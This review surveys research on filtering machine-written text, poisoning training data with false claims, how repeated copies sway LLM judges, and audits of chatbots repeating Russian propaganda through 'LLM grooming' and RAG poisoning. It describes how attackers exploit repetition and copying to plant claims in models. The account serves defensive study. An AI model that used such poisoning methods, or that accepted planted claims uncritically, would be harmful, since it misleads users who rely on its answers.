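Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, studied the realistic case where developers don't know which texts are human. They trained a detector and used its output to decide how much each text should count in training, a method called importance sampling. With two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, the method prevented collapse, and it also improved performance when the data contained enough human text.

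Weighting is more flexible than deletion. Dey and Donoho write the general form as a model that minimises

$$\sum_i \omega_i\,L(Z_i;\theta)$$

where *L* measures how badly the model with settings θ predicts the text $Z_i$, and $\omega_i$ is that text's weight. Deleting a text means giving it a weight of zero. A developer who is unsure about a page can give it a half.

Deletion is easier to analyse. If a corpus has a machine-written share *p*, and the detector has sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, the machine-written share after filtering is

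$$p'=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

The table applies this to a hypothetical corpus that is 25 percent machine-written. The second row uses the rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for open Pangram on English text. The third row uses open Pangram's sensitivity in other languages and assumes the same false positive rate.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Machine text left | Human text lost |
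|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 3.3% | 1% |
| 72% | 4.5% | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| 36% | 4.5% | 18% | 4.5% |

A good detector removes most of the problem, but a poor one removes little of it and still discards human writing. The discarded writing may not be a random sample. Jarvis and colleagues warn that detectors can mistake uncommon language for machine output and delete authentic writing from communities that have little of it online. Collapse would also harm these communities' languages the most, because their share of the data is already small.

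Filtering out machine-written text can also remove a person's reporting when the text is rewritten news. Deleting a rewrite loses no reporting if the original is also in the corpus. But if the publisher has blocked the crawler, a flagged rewrite may be the corpus's only account of a council vote, and deleting it removes the facts along with the model's wording.

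## Experiments on repeated claims in training and in context

A language model treats fifty rewrites of one agency story like fifty independent reports of the same event. Journalists who follow the two-source rule would count one source, because they ask where each outlet got its information. How much confidence a claim deserves depends on how many independent sources it has.

> *This example is hypothetical.* Before anyone reports a claim, it is as likely to be true as false, and an outlet is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 3 to 1 (75 percent). Reports from three outlets that each investigated the claim raise them to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1 (96 percent). Three rewrites of the same report leave them at 3 to 1.

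Repeated claims can appear in a model's training data, where they affect its weights, or in its context, the text it receives along with a question, such as search results. Researchers have tested both, nearly always with false claims they wrote themselves.

### Training on a rising share of false claims

Developers sometimes update a finished model by continuing its pretraining on newer text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, did this to Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using text that contained errors. They paired well-established facts with plausible wrong answers, such as the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal. They wrote both versions in five styles: encyclopedia, news, forum, social media and academic. In one false news item, the organisers of a street hockey tournament ask players to bring a rubber ball, where the true answer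 is a puck.

The training text covered 52 such facts and nothing else. The dose was the share of the statements that were false.

| False share of the training statements | Answers that gave the false fact |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to 64% in the largest model |

The abstract gives "over 55%" for the range from 50 to 100 percent, which does not match the results in the table. About 25 to 35 percent of answers were ambiguous at nearly every dose, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones.

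The false answers come to roughly six-tenths of the dose in every row. That is close to what one would expect of a program trained to predict text, which learns how often each version occurs. Churina and colleagues emphasise sudden change, but the jumps they found were over time. A model's preference between two answers often stayed level for a long stretch of training and then flipped. They measured the preference as

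$$\Delta LL=\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x)$$

where $p(y^+\mid x)$ and $p(y^-\mid x)$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the true and the false answer to question *x*. A model that gives "cheetah" 60 percent and "tiger" 20 percent has a ΔLL of about 1.1, and a flip makes the number negative. When all the training text was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps.

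Well-known, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. The errors from training in English carried over only partly to Russian. Correct answers to questions in Russian also became less frequent, but more of the wrong answers were ambiguous than in English.

These doses are much larger than they sound, because ten percent means that one in ten statements of the same fact was false, in a corpus that covered no other subject. In a real update, a few false statements about hockey would be spread among billions of words on other subjects, and Yandex's long training runs suggest that dilution weakens what a model learns from any one page. The largest model in the experiment also had only 7 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models have.

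In another respect, the experiment probably understates the risk for news. The models had already learned the true answers in their original training, so the false text had to displace them. A model has no earlier knowledge of last night's council vote, so everything it learns about the vote comes from the first reports it reads.

### Why varied wording makes a claim easier to learn

Churina and colleagues wrote every false claim in many forms, so their experiment can't show the effect of identical copies. Behnia and colleagues varied the number of forms each fact took, using the tiny models and artificial facts that helped to explain the benefits of synthetic rephrasing. Their 100 facts were pairs of arbitrary symbols. They hid each pair in filler symbols generated by one of ten templates, and controlled how many of the templates each fact appeared in. Then they gave the model the first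 symbol of a pair inside a template it had never seen with that fact, and checked whether it produced the second.

Every model eventually recalled the facts perfectly in familiar templates. But when a fact had appeared in only one or two of the ten templates, some models never learned to recall it in a new one, however long they trained. Facts that appeared in many templates took longer to learn but were easier to recall in new templates. If training stopped early, a moderate number of templates worked best.

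No pair of symbols in this experiment was truer than another, so the result should hold for false claims too. A model may learn the claim itself from a hundred rewrites of an error, but only the wording from a hundred identical reprints. Deduplication makes this worse because it leaves mainly the rewrites. However, variety has a drawback when training stops early, and a claim on a few dozen web pages may be closer to that case, since developers train on most web text only about once. The models in the experiment had four layers and a vocabulary of arbitrary symbols, and nobody has measured the effect in a large model with real errors from news sites.

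### Judges that count copies

Repetition also affects models when it occurs in context rather than in training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave models conflicting information attributed to invented sources. The models preferred some kinds of source to others, but repeating the information from a less credible source reversed the preference. The researchers developed a correction that reduced this bias by up to 79.2 percent while keeping at least 72.5 percent of the original preferences.

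Metales and colleagues, whose detectors for reprints and rewrites were described earlier, spent most of their study on whether repeated reports are copies of one another, which Schuster and colleagues did not examine. Metales and colleagues tested four models as judges, which decide whether a claim is true before another model learns it. A typical claim was "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima". Ta Tasken does not exist, so a judge could rely only on the reports it received, each a single sentence attributed to an invented outlet.

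The researchers had labelled 80 such claims as lies. The table shows the share that each judge accepted as true.

| Judge | One report | Three identical | Ten identical | Three wordings | Three identical, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
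| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Without any report, no judge accepted more than 1 percent of the claims. Two extra copies of a report were enough for the two smaller judges, which ran on the researchers' own machines, to accept the claims, and the truthful note did not prevent this. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after a single report, so its acceptance rate could rise only slightly.

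Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note, but it seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than a count of sources. It accepted claims 64 percent of the time when given one report with no note, but never when given three copies with the note, although these contain the same evidence as the single report. It also rejected true claims about invented people. A careless label could therefore make the model reject real news.

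In a smaller test where all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies and phi4 accepted 62 percent. Llama 3.2 was therefore responding to the number of outlets, and a rewriting network supplies many outlets. In another small test, attributing the identical copies to Reuters, AP and BBC News did not make any judge more likely to accept the lies.

The test closest to automated rewriting used three differently worded reports with a note that they were rewrites of one story. Llama 3.2 accepted 57 percent of the lies, phi4 99 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that responded best to labels, accepted 36 percent, far fewer than without the note but far more than when the copies were identical.

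Gemini 2.5 Pro was less likely to accept false claims that contradicted facts it already knew. With no report in context, it accepted 6 percent of such claims, compared with 16 percent after three identical reports and 31 percent after three differently worded ones. For genuine updates to known facts, the figures were 6, 11 and 41 percent. Rewording the reports increased acceptance of both false claims and genuine updates, and much of what newspapers print updates known facts.

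The drop from three copies to ten in the two smaller judges remains unexplained. The researchers ruled out prompt length as the cause for phi4, and cut-off answers account for only part of the drop. The effect of repetition therefore can't be treated as a smooth curve, and a judge's behaviour with three reports is a poor guide to its behaviour with fifty.

### Learning from a simulated news stream

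The researchers then used the judges in a simulated news stream. A small student model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, learned claims as reports arrived over 30 days. The stream contained 400 true facts about invented people, 100 genuine updates to known facts and 171 lies. One to three independent chains of reports supported each true claim. Each lie appeared either in an original report and ten copies, or in two reports from sources that had agreed on it without copying each other.

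Simply counting reports failed badly. A rule that accepted a claim after three reports let in every copied lie and only a quarter of the truths, because most true stories had fewer than three reports. Counting separate chains was little better. The copy detector caught a reprint 92 percent of the time, so the chance that it missed at least one of a lie's ten copies was

$$1-0.92^{10}\approx0.57$$

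The rule counted each missed copy as a second source and accepted 57 percent of the copied lies, so a liar can defeat such a rule by publishing more copies.

The better defence kept the judge, but software first grouped the reports into copy chains and gave the judge only the earliest report from each.

| Judge | Copied lies accepted, all reports | Copied lies accepted, one per chain | Truths accepted, all reports | Truths accepted, one per chain |
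|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

The defence reduced accepted lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and accepted truths by at most 4.2 points, but it didn't make up for a bad judge. With Llama 3.2 as judge, lies made up 41 percent of the accepted claims when it was given all the reports and 33 percent when it was given one per chain. Both results are worse than using no judge, because if the student had learned everything, 25 percent of the claims it learned would have been lies.

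Once a claim got past the judge, repetition made little difference. A student trained on every copy of the lies about invented people learned 86 percent of them, and a student trained only on the first report of each lie learned 83 percent. Churina and colleagues measured a steady rise with repetition, but their models received true and false versions of the same fact, which competed. The lies about invented people had no competing versions, and one exposure, with later replays, was enough for the student to learn most of them.

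At first the defence used only the text detector, which gave no protection against reworded lies because it recognises none of the machine rewrites. Metales and colleagues then added the entity-novelty test and ran both detectors on 15,084 real news articles, each with a claim inserted after its first line.

| Claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
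|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The row for reprints is partly circular because the researchers had found those reprints with the same detector. The rows for rewrites don't have this problem and are the most encouraging result in the study. With phi4 as judge, the share of reworded lies about invented people that the student learned fell from 93 to 26 percent.

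How much the defence reduced acceptance of true claims depended on the judge. Llama 3.2 had been accepting many true claims because several outlets repeated them, and its acceptance rate for them fell by 10 percentage points without the repetition. The defence also did nothing about two colluding sources, because neither had copied the other.

The judges read only the outlet's name and the inserted sentence. A full article would give them more evidence, including inconsistent details, but also more text that sounds credible. All the reports of a claim also shared the invented person's name, which makes independent reports look more like copies than they normally would. Nobody has yet tested the defence on claims that occur naturally in the news.

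### Planted lies and ordinary errors

In all these experiments, every copy of a lie makes the same false claim. Ordinary rewriting introduces errors along the way, and the number of versions that share an error depends on how the error arose.

> *This example is hypothetical.* Fifty sites each write a version directly from the wire story about the Pellworth cannery. One changes the day of the illness from Tuesday to Thursday, so 2 percent of the versions have the wrong day. Twenty change "may have caused" to "caused", so 40 percent of the versions present the ammonia leak as an established cause.

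A rate of 40 percent is realistic for some models. When Belem and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite scientific findings as news, it made about that share of them sound more certain. A rate of 2 percent would be below the lowest dose in the experiment by Churina and colleagues, while 40 percent would be close to the middle one. Repeated rewriting of a single story is therefore unlikely to teach a model the wrong day, but it could plausibly teach it the wrong degree of certainty.

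The comparison is loose because "cheetah" and "tiger" can't both be right, whereas a model can learn both that the leak may have caused the illness and that it did, and use whichever wording suits the prompt. None of the experiments used a lost hedge or a missing attribution as the false claim, although rewriting produces these errors more reliably than any others.

Later versions in a chain of rewrites inherit earlier mistakes, so even a wrong day could reach the highest doses in that experiment. Showing a judge only the earliest report from each chain would help, because that report is the least likely to have drifted. It would not help if the original wire story was wrong.

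### The Pravda network

Some propagandists try to exploit repetition directly. The best-known case is the Pravda network, about 150 sites that target 49 countries in dozens of languages. It only republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. One of its main English sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The Project concluded that the articles were probably meant for software, and called the tactic LLM grooming.

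In an audit published in March 2025, NewsGuard tested whether AI chatbots repeated false claims spread by a Moscow-based network. The AI Incident Database reprinted the full text as *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Analysts put 15 of the network's false claims to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 percent repeated the claim, 48.22 percent refuted it and the rest did neither.

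The one-third figure overstates how often an ordinary user would see a false claim, because two of the three kinds of prompt pushed the chatbot towards the claim. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a general caution.

The audit also doesn't show that the Pravda sites were the source. Only 56 answers linked to the network, and some of those refuted the claim. About 151 answers repeated a claim, so at least 95 did so without linking to a Pravda site. Two of the ten chatbots didn't cite sources at all, which could explain many of the missing links, but the claims had also circulated on other Russian outlets.

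Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, challenged the audit, arguing that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts, had used obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and had mixed claims that chatbots repeated with claims that they flagged as disinformation. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, in four separate sessions per chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 percent), nearly all from Copilot, linked to Pravda sites, and only four of those used the links to support the claim.

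Five prompts taken from NewsGuard produced 14 of the links, and five about very specific claims found only on Pravda sites produced 20. Three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers concluded that the links appeared mostly because of data voids, which are topics that reliable outlets cover so little that a search returns whatever else exists.

This is a good explanation of when the links appear, but it doesn't rule out grooming. A newly invented story is always a data void at first because no reputable outlet has had a reason to mention it, so whoever invents one and spreads it across 150 sites both creates the void and fills it. The researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately. Their results show that this strategy works poorly on subjects the press covers well, but 13 prompts in English are too few to settle how often it works elsewhere.

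Some of the original failures may no longer occur. In NewsGuard's audit, six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. In an informal re-test that the University of Technology Sydney published in November 2025 (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected the claim.

### Newer tests of chatbots

Tests from 2026 give very different rates, mainly because the researchers asked different questions. The think tank Demos analysed about 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31 percent used them without mentioning their origin, and 52 percent refuted them.

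The Global Disinformation Index deliberately tested models on data voids. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated a contested or false claim in about 70 percent of 128 answers. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral presented it as true in 48 percent and Claude in 28 percent. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral gave four different kinds of answer across eight attempts, ranging from saying there was no evidence to a flat yes.

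GDI's 70 percent and the 5 percent found by Alyukov and colleagues do not show a trend, because GDI selected questions that only pro-Kremlin sites had covered and counted answers as repeating a claim even when they attributed it to its source. Both results fit the idea that chatbots do badly when there is little other coverage to find.

In the largest test, described in *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) asked four AI search assistants ordinary election questions around Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October 2026 and collected 18,263 answers. They asked the same 54 questions in three languages over ten weeks, according to Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026).

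| Language of the question | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of the hostile citations. Most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions, which the assistants rarely identified as such. Hostile citations did not become more common before the election. A similar test during Sweden's election found hostile sources in 20.9 percent of Russian-language answers. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants search for and select sources, not to a coordinated campaign.

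This test also weakens the case for data voids as a general explanation, since the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. But the answers were generally factual, so the test measured which sources were cited, while Alyukov and colleagues and GDI mainly measured whether false claims survived. For example, a Russian-speaking voter could get a correct answer about polling stations with a link to a state broadcaster.

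### Search results or training data

These audits are often presented as evidence that propaganda has got into models' training. Nearly all of what they measured is better explained by search. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, only weeks before the audit appeared, which is too soon for a developer to have trained and released a model on it. Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for the search-time tactic of planting false material on sites that look credible. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that the system retrieves documents and gives them to the model along with the question.)

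If a search engine drops a bad site today, the next answer won't draw on it. Developers can't remove a claim from a model's weights so easily, and further training on correct text may outweigh the claim without erasing it. A model that never learned a story in training can still repeat it if it appears in search results.

Links don't reliably show whether an answer came from search or from training. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so an answer without a link may still have come from a search. A cleaner test would compare the same model's answers to the same questions with search on and off, and compare models trained before and after a false story appeared.

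By a rough estimate, it is hard to fill much of a training corpus with false articles, but it may be easy to dominate its coverage of a single subject. If crawlers collected all 3.6 million Pravda articles and each had 800 tokens, they would total about 2.9 billion tokens, or 0.02 percent of the 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3. For a story that exists only on those sites, however, the false share of statements would be close to 100 percent, the highest share that Churina and colleagues tested. It is unknown whether a model would learn such a story from so few pages, most of which are near-copies that deduplication would delete.

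At least one developer has acted before this question is settled. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the training data and also filtered Russian-language text by topic. They believe they are the first to do this. Among their reasons they cite NewsGuard's finding that chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time, but that finding concerns chatbots that search the web and is weak evidence about training. Filtering takes little effort and is still a reasonable precaution, particularly for a model meant to work well in Russian.

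Blocking a site does not block its claims, since other sites may carry the same story in different words. GDI tested Claude with and without a blocklist of 191 sites applied to its searches. Blocklisted sites appeared in the searches for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed between the two runs, at 10 and 13 of 34, though a sample this small could easily hide a modest effect.
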